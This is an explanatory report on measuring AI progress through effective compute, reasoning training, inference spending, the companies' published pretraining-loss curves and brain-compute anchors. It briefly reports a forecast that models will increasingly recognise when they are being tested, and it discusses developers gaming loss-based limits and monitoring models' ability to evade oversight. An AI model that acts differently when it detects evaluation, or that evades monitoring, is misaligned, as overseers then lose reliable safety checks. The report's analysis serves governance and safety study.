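Comparing one agent with another avoids the problem. On a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct, a simpler agent. Davidson and colleagues estimated from two OpenAI models that ten times the training compute added 15 points, which gives LATS a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400, over ReAct. They called this estimate very uncertain because two models are too few to tell whether scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

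### Reasoning training

The largest change in post-training since that survey is *reasoning training*, in which developers use reinforcement learning to improve the chain of steps a model writes before its answer. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) converted the gain from reasoning training into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They made similar estimates on two math tests, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

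These estimates rest on guesses about which plain model each reasoning model was built on, and pairing GPT-4o with the later o3 is the most speculative. The fitted curve is also suspect because newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and may understate the CEG of reasoning. When the CEG is very large, the plain model in the comparison could not be built, because there is not enough text to pretrain it.

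The gain again depends on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on a math competition test as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models were no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, including one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. Math answers are easy to check automatically, which makes math easy to train on, but Epoch AI found enough exceptions to doubt that this fully explains the differences between tasks.

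Reasoning training can use much more compute than the enhancements of 2023. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1. That is about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model.

A single CEG of 10 also describes only the initial gain from reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several possible trends fit four measures of capability. On three, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best fit was a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. The fourth, a set of machine learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of math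 and programming.

If the ECI trends reflect reasoning alone, the CEG from reasoning has kept growing. According to Epoch AI's figures, the lead of the best reasoning models over the best non-reasoning models grows by 8 points a year. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.4 each year. At the slope Ho and colleagues measured on the Llama models, the factor is about 7. But companies also stopped putting their best efforts into non-reasoning models, which would widen the gap.

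Heavier use of reinforcement learning, models that generate reasoning tokens before the answer, and more inference compute all arrived at almost the same time, so Epoch AI's trends can't separate their effects. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI tried to separate them by looking at Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking turned off. About half of the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured as a CEG on a logarithmic scale, remained, which suggested that better training and longer outputs contributed about equally.

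The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the newer model wrote answers about twice as long even with extended thinking off. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and read off the score it would get at the older model's length. The gap between that score and the older model's is the gain from better training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

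| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's method handles the difference in answer length better than Epoch AI's did, but it covers only one pair of models from one company. Longer answers supplied most of the points, but the longest used about 30 times as many tokens, and the older model could not have made good use of them without reasoning training. Neither the training nor the longer answers would have produced the whole gain alone.

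### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

More computation while answering can take the place of computation in training. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated the rate of exchange from several techniques, including repeated attempts at a problem and search in board games. For language models, it depends on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
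|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that do not depend on specific facts | 10- to 100-fold | About 10-fold |
| Tasks that need sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100- to 1,000-fold | About 100-fold |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checking, such as coding and formal proofs | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

AlphaCode is an example where answers are easy to check. A small version that made a million attempts at each problem outperformed a version with about 100 times its training compute that made 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were equally long, the small version used about 33 times as much inference compute, because it made 1,000 times as many attempts with one-thirtieth of the parameters.

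Companies also make the opposite exchange and spend more on training so that each answer costs less. A common scaling law describes how this works:

L = E + G × N^(−g) + H × D^(−h)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, G, H, g and h are constants that researchers fit to data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and generating each token of an answer takes about 2 × N. A smaller N reduces the compute needed per token but raises the middle term, so the developer has to increase D to keep the loss the same. With the values fitted for DeepMind's Chinchilla study, Epoch AI calculated that a developer could cut inference compute about 5-fold by using about 16 times as much training compute. If N is too small, the middle term is so large that no amount of data can bring the model to the same loss.

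A company that trains a small model on a great deal of text gets a worse loss than it could have reached with the same training compute. This may still be a good choice for a product with millions of users, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. But an outsider who estimates effective compute by comparing the model with an older one trained for the lowest loss would underestimate the efficiency multiplier.

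*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked the exchange rate between training and inference compute against reasoning models. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's range for most tasks.

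Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a larger model uses more compute per token. If ten times the training compute were split equally between scaling parameters and scaling data, the larger models would have about three times the parameters. The 14-fold difference in tokens would then be only about a 4.5-fold difference in inference compute. Many recent models don't split training compute this way, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

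Inference compute can substitute for training compute only within limits. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the useful range, in many cases, at a few orders of magnitude at most. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every release period, though that number was usually higher for newer models. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget.

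The benefit of additional thinking varies with the model and the task. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger took nine times as much compute to train. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on a test of customer service tasks with tools, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that additional thinking helps large models most on hard problems, while small models have room to catch up on easier ones.

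A model's capability depends on how much computation it can use per task. Suppose 25 times the inference compute can replace ten times the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would then perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP if it could use 25 times as much computation on each task, so its effective compute would be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP depending on how much inference compute it was allowed. Matching a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP this way would take 25³, or nearly 16,000, times the inference compute, and the gains would probably stop long before that.

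### Spending per task

If better results come from longer answers, much of recent progress may come from users paying more for each task. Ord made this case for AI agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the spending allowed per task. Each curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ord divided the spending by the length of the task in human working time to get an hourly cost.

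At their cheapest points, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the top of their range. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but noted that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were only estimates.

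A reply from 2026, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, looks at the cost of individual runs. For each model, the analyst took completed tasks near its time horizon and divided the cost of the run by the cost of paying a human to do the same task. The typical ratio for current models was about 3%, with no upward trend. Capping spending at one thirty-second of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

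The two analyses disagree because they calculate hourly cost from different figures. A time horizon is a statistical estimate from tasks of many lengths, and successes on very long tasks raise it. Ord divided the spending limit needed to complete those long tasks by the shorter horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but according to the reply, its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. By this account, Ord's method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

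The cost of actual runs is better evidence of what people pay, but it has its own bias, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed runs raised the costs of o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend across models. Differences in scaffolding also make the models harder to compare, since METR did not run them all in the same software.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI spending per task can rise. Suppose one model completes one-hour tasks for $3 each, and its successor completes ten-hour tasks for $30 each. Spending per task has risen tenfold, but so has the cost of hiring a person to do the task, so the AI's cost is still the same fraction of the human cost. Redwood Research uses the term *inference scaling* only for gains that come from raising this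 fraction.

Ord's finding on the math tests is a case of inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet used up to 30 times as many tokens on the same problems. The growth in time horizons, the subject of Ord's other finding, seems to come mainly from completing larger tasks at a roughly constant share of human cost. Spending limits still affect comparisons between agents. In the example, a limit of $3 per task would hide most of the successor's advantage, because the successor would run out of money on the long tasks.

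More spending could raise capability further, but the gain depends on the scaffolding as well as the model. According to the reply, METR found longer time horizons with larger token budgets, but the benefit was fairly small when the agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. METR's curves may also understate what agents can do on a small budget. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, its author points out that METR got the low-budget results by cutting agents off early rather than trying to get the best performance from them within that budget.

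High costs at the frontier may not last long. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, but that the price of any given level of performance fell very quickly. Ruiloba Portilla put the median fall at 73-fold a year for one broad index. A weighted average gave 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one unusual threshold, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* makes a similar point in reply to Ord. These price falls partly reflect cheaper chips and stronger competition, so they don't directly measure savings in compute.

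METR (2026) has proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the amount of money at which a human becomes more cost-effective than an AI agent. Below that amount, the agent achieves more for the same spending. The costs include human labor, the agent's tokens and the computing time for experiments.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in labor. Agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* reports horizons from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

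METR did not test the stronger models released since then, and the human cost is a rough estimate based on interviews and an AI model's judgment. The agents also worked alone, whereas researchers usually direct them. A person who knew when to use an agent and when to take over might do better than a person or an agent alone at every budget, but in some of METR's earlier experiments, people did worse with AI than without it.

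## What companies' own measurements show

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a history of their pretraining losses, and Anthropic also disclosed an upper limit on the training compute used for most of its recent models. Companies rarely publish such figures. Outsiders can use them to check whether frontier models' capability scores rise as loss falls.

### A safety rule based on effective compute

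Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months in any case. The policy gave loss on a test set as one example of how to track the increase.

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus, but fell below the fourfold trigger. Anthropic ran safety tests anyway. Outsiders disputed how it had calculated the increase, because it published neither the figure nor the method.

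The answer could easily depend on the performance measure. Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site. A multiplier based on loss would therefore show almost no growth in effective compute across the three models. But their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed for the ECI, that 10-point rise is equivalent to 4.6 times the compute, enough to set off the trigger.

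Anthropic revised the rule in October 2024. The fourfold comparison now applied to automated tests in risky subjects, and six months of accumulated post-training improvements became a separate trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one based on regular risk reports and dropped the fourfold rule.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that the models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904, or a perplexity of 2.5.

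The test text was held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI had turned to such private text by the time of GPT-4.5. Models trained on much of the internet often see public test questions, or close variants, during training, so their scores can improve through memorization.

Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If that is right, loss measures general intelligence more directly than any collection of tasks. Loss also reflects gains from both better methods and bigger computers. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

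Pachocki also expects further "transformative capabilities" to appear as models enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, in a forecast quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He doesn't know what these capabilities will be and warns that companies may not be testing for them yet. He also expects current ways of checking model safety to become less reliable, partly because models will more often recognize that they are being tested.

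The post therefore proposed *common limits*, based on loss and other measurements, which companies would agree not to cross until they reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

### A sharp bend in early 2026

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham at METR published an analysis of the curve. They fitted two straight lines that meet at the date that gave the best fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit.

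The exact ratio is uncertain because the fit estimates four values (two slopes, a starting level and the date of the bend) from only about a dozen points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The bend changes forecasts a lot. Extending the slow trend from GPT-4o gives a loss of roughly 0.87 in February 2026. OpenAI's models would enter Pachocki's window around March 2027 at the faster rate, but not until late 2033 at the slower rate.

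The curve doesn't show how much effective compute the drop in loss represents. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, an outsider has to assume both the exponent of the scaling law and the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The table below assumes an exponent of 0.05 and starts from a loss of 0.87.

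| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute from one year at the slow rate | Growth from one year at the fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7× | 52× |
| 0.3 | 2.2× | 600× |
| 0.5 | 3.4× | 57,000× |

All three floors are compatible with the published losses. The models rank the same under all three, but the gain in 2026 ranges from 50-fold to more than 50,000-fold. Any growth rate for effective compute derived from the new curve therefore depends mostly on the assumed floor.

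### Delayed gains and measurement problems

The simplest alternative to a lasting acceleration is that progress was delayed and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend. OpenAI could also use the computing power it had built up in the meantime for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart, enough time for a run of three to four months, the usual outside estimate for a company's largest run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but regards it as the default explanation.

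On this view, the flat years and the steep months should be treated as one period. Averaging METR's slow rate over two years of delay with its fast rate over the nine months from February to November 2026 gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the slow rate but well under half the fast one. Future models should help show which explanation is right. The curve should flatten once the backlog runs out if OpenAI was working through one, but should keep falling steeply if its research has really become faster, perhaps with help from AI.

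Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for a change in *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text in fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict.

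Suppose the old tokenizer split a file into 1,000 tokens and a model had an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 900 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 900, but its average is 1.00. The model looks worse by 0.10, which equals more than four years of progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected switch of this size would have hidden real progress before 2026. Adding that progress back would raise the earlier rate to about 0.05 a year and reduce the acceleration from sevenfold to about threefold. The switch wouldn't explain why loss began to fall quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

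The choice of text could also matter. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data among the things companies adjust during pretraining. More code would tend to lower loss on OpenAI's codebase, even if the model became no better at predicting medical papers or novels. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well language models predict 546 kinds of English text and code, because good predictions on one kind do not guarantee good predictions on another. A similar breakdown for OpenAI's models would show whether the 2026 fall in loss extended to other kinds of text.

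### Equal loss, unequal ability

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to basing limits on it alone, because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll quotes his conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed loss.

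OpenAI's models provide the clearest comparison. These are oaoage's figures for loss and capability from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

oaoage labels the score AECI, apparently Anthropic's version of the ECI. Like the original, it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

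GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Lorica (2026) also singles out GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

o3's effective compute is 5–10% higher than GPT-4o's when calculated from the difference in loss, with an exponent of 0.05 and a floor anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It is about 29 times as high when calculated instead from the difference in scores, with 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The second figure also depends on how long o3 reasons before it answers.

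Loss did track capability when pretraining was the main thing that changed. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o, and neither had reasoning training. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score 10 points higher. Anthropic's curve ends with a similar case, where 机器之心 describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than the earlier ones and was also clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. That is consistent with Pachocki's argument, but Anthropic may have improved the November model's post-training too.

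### Why the capability indices did not bend

Techkoll reports that METR found no jump matching the steep fall in loss in 2026, either in the ECI or in METR's own index, the MCI (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The fall should have produced a jump in test scores if loss were a good guide to capability.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 provide a way to estimate the missing jump. If each fall of 0.028 in loss adds 10 points, the slow rate of 0.022 a year would add about 8 points a year, close to the 6 that Epoch AI measured among models without reasoning training. The fast rate of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, but the best scores in 2026 kept to a trend of 14 points a year.

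Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation in a research note of December 5. According to Techkoll's account, models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either ability raises scores. The balance between these abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Better use of tokens could therefore have raised scores in 2024 and 2025 while loss barely changed, and better pretraining could have become the main cause of gains in 2026. METR describes its notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

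This explanation fits the first period well, since it matches the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, but it fits 2026 less well. Even if models had stopped getting better at using tokens, the fall in loss could have added at most 14 points a year, a quarter of the 56 points predicted above. So either a given fall in loss by then added much less capability than it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, or models had become considerably worse at using tokens, which seems unlikely.

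The lower return has several possible explanations. The conversion rate rests on only one pair of models, which is weak evidence, and GPT-4.5's size may have raised its test scores in ways that its loss on code did not reflect. OpenAI's recent gains may be concentrated in code. The index may also compress differences among the strongest models, in which case capability accelerated in 2026 but the test results did not show it.

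The best score at any time comes from whichever company is ahead, so a trend in best scores can also reflect one company's progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that the ECI's acceleration that year came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. At each company, the pace roughly doubled once. Some observers credit the later acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic later, and notes that nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when agents were much weaker.

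The timing partly supports nostalgebraist. A one-time change that reached two companies at different dates would produce this pattern, but so would two unrelated causes. The cause matters for forecasting because a method that arrives late raises the pace once, while AI systems that speed up research could keep raising it.

### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI and Anthropic measured their models on different text, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable, according to oaoage. Techkoll reports that in METR's comparison, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. This is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The difference gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up after a delay, since a new technique that transformed pretraining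 across the industry should have bent both curves sharply.

Even slopes are only roughly comparable between companies. The significance of a 0.05 fall in loss depends on how hard the text is to predict and how far each company's loss is from its floor.

Tokenizers add another complication. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Under a common limit on loss per token, Anthropic's models would appear closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI. The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text:

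loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

Both tokenizers give the same result for the 1,000-token file, because the total loss is 900 and the number of bytes is the same with either one. Several OpenAI employees responded to Davidmanheim's objection by saying that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki's post was not a detailed proposal. Companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of all their training data.

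A limit would also give companies a reason to make the number look worse. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the capabilities it cares about, for example by excluding code that resembles the test text from the training data. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agrees that a company could sabotage its score on a known dataset.

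Honest companies would also adapt to a cap on loss. According to oaoage, one of Kaplan's objections is that such a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. Stein-Perlman adds that a limit on finished models would let companies keep inventing better methods, which they could use as soon as the limit was lifted. Kaplan's alternative is to track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

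### Less compute than outsiders assumed

The disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP concerns the link between compute and loss. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, some of the models below that level advanced the frontier of capability, and some used much less compute than that. McCandlish concludes that compute is a poorer guide to how fast the frontier advances than people had expected, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

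This is direct evidence from Anthropic that raw training compute can mislead. It does not give the efficiency multiplier, because Anthropic published only an upper limit for most of its models and its rivals have not published their figures. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than other companies but acknowledges having no access to their data.

Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has advised regulators to use 10²⁵. A lower threshold covers more models, but it will need lowering again as methods improve. The slowest of the common estimates is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take 10²⁵ about two years later.

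For the same reason, backslashN worries about proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that every cluster big enough to use them dangerously was monitored. At the speed per chip in the European Commission's worked example, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days, and 10,000 chips would take eight months. If that much compute is enough for a frontier model, inspectors would have to find far smaller clusters than the proposal assumes.

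### From loss to new capabilities

How compute relates to capability depends on how far a given amount of compute, with given methods, lowers a model's loss, and on what a model with that loss can do. Scaling laws predict the loss fairly well within the range a company has tested, and companies rely on these predictions when they plan large runs.

Experiments on small models suggest that the second link can be strong. Du (2024) compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. In that setting, an outsider who knew the loss would learn little more from knowing the compute. However, these models were trained in similar ways, without the heavy reinforcement learning that leading companies now use after pretraining.

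In the same experiments, models did no better than random guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they began to improve. A plot of scores on those tasks for only the models with losses above that level would have been flat, with no warning of the change. This fits Pachocki's expectation that a lower loss will bring capabilities nobody can name in advance. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of OpenAI's loss.

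For models above human level, loss has one advantage over benchmarks. Measuring it doesn't require human experts to write harder questions, and it can keep falling after a model has answered every question on a test correctly. A company could plausibly forecast when it will train a model with a loss of 0.69. But the forecast would leave out gains from reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning, which at OpenAI came to 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. People would also still have to build the model and think of the right tests before they could list what it can do.

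## Brain compute and other ways to mark human level on the scale

Neither training compute nor pretraining loss has a built-in reference point for human ability. A developer can know that one model has ten times the effective compute of another without knowing where a person would fall on the same scale. One way to set that point is to estimate how much computation a human brain does. Another is to estimate how low a model's loss must fall before a reader can't tell its writing from a person's.

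### How much computation a brain's work takes

The most detailed estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), for which Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks could do the same job, but a better design might need far fewer. People often call such estimates *brain-equivalent compute*, though Carlsmith avoids claiming that any one figure is equivalent to the brain.

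Carlsmith puts the most weight on the *mechanistic method*, which adds up the compute needed to imitate the signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second, synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes every second. A simple model of a spike reaching a synapse takes about one operation, but he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron should fire takes 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain.

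Learning and slower chemical signals also take computation. Carlsmith's best guess is that they fit within this range, but he is unsure about learning in particular. Scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron would give about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The requirement could also be lower, because much of what neurons do may be noise or duplication that a machine could skip.

The *functional method* estimates the brain's compute by scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can partly do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as big as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than this, and scaling up the compute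 used by newer neural networks that predict its output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith made a similar estimate from the visual cortex. An efficient image recognition network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second, roughly the human rate. If recognizing images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain, and fully matching people would take 100 times the network's computation, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his values for these two assumptions "very made-up", and his other choices give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

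The *limit method* uses Landauer's principle from physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ideal computer that erased one bit per operation could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the same power. With the multiplier circuits in chips at the time, which erase many more bits per operation, the limit would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The brain might compute in ways that erase very few bits, so the method doesn't give a strict upper bound on the FLOP/s a computer would need to match it.

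Finally, the *communication method* estimates the brain's compute from how fast information moves through it. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which gave 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, so a machine with the same ratio and the brain's communication speed would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A looser comparison with a single V100 chip suggested 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

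In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. Hardware that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is now ordinary. Two H100 chips reach that rate at the speed used in the European Commission's worked example. The supercomputer Fugaku was about 400 times as fast in 2020, when nobody had software that could match a person across most mental tasks.

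### From a rate to a training total

Training a system can take far more compute than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image recognition network that uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took a billion times as much to train.

The simplest way to get from one to the other is to treat growing up as a training run. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

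The mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a total between 10²² and 10²⁶. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the total would be 10³⁰.

This calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the infant brain's wiring and learning rules before birth. A developer starts instead with random parameters and whatever learning methods researchers have found. The 10²⁴ FLOP therefore covers one lifetime's learning with a very good algorithm, but not the search for that algorithm. A worse algorithm might need far more compute to learn the same things.

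### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this gap in a 2020 draft report. She asked how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a *transformative* model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared six possible answers, known as *biological anchors*. These are the medians in Epoch AI's guide to the draft:

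| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
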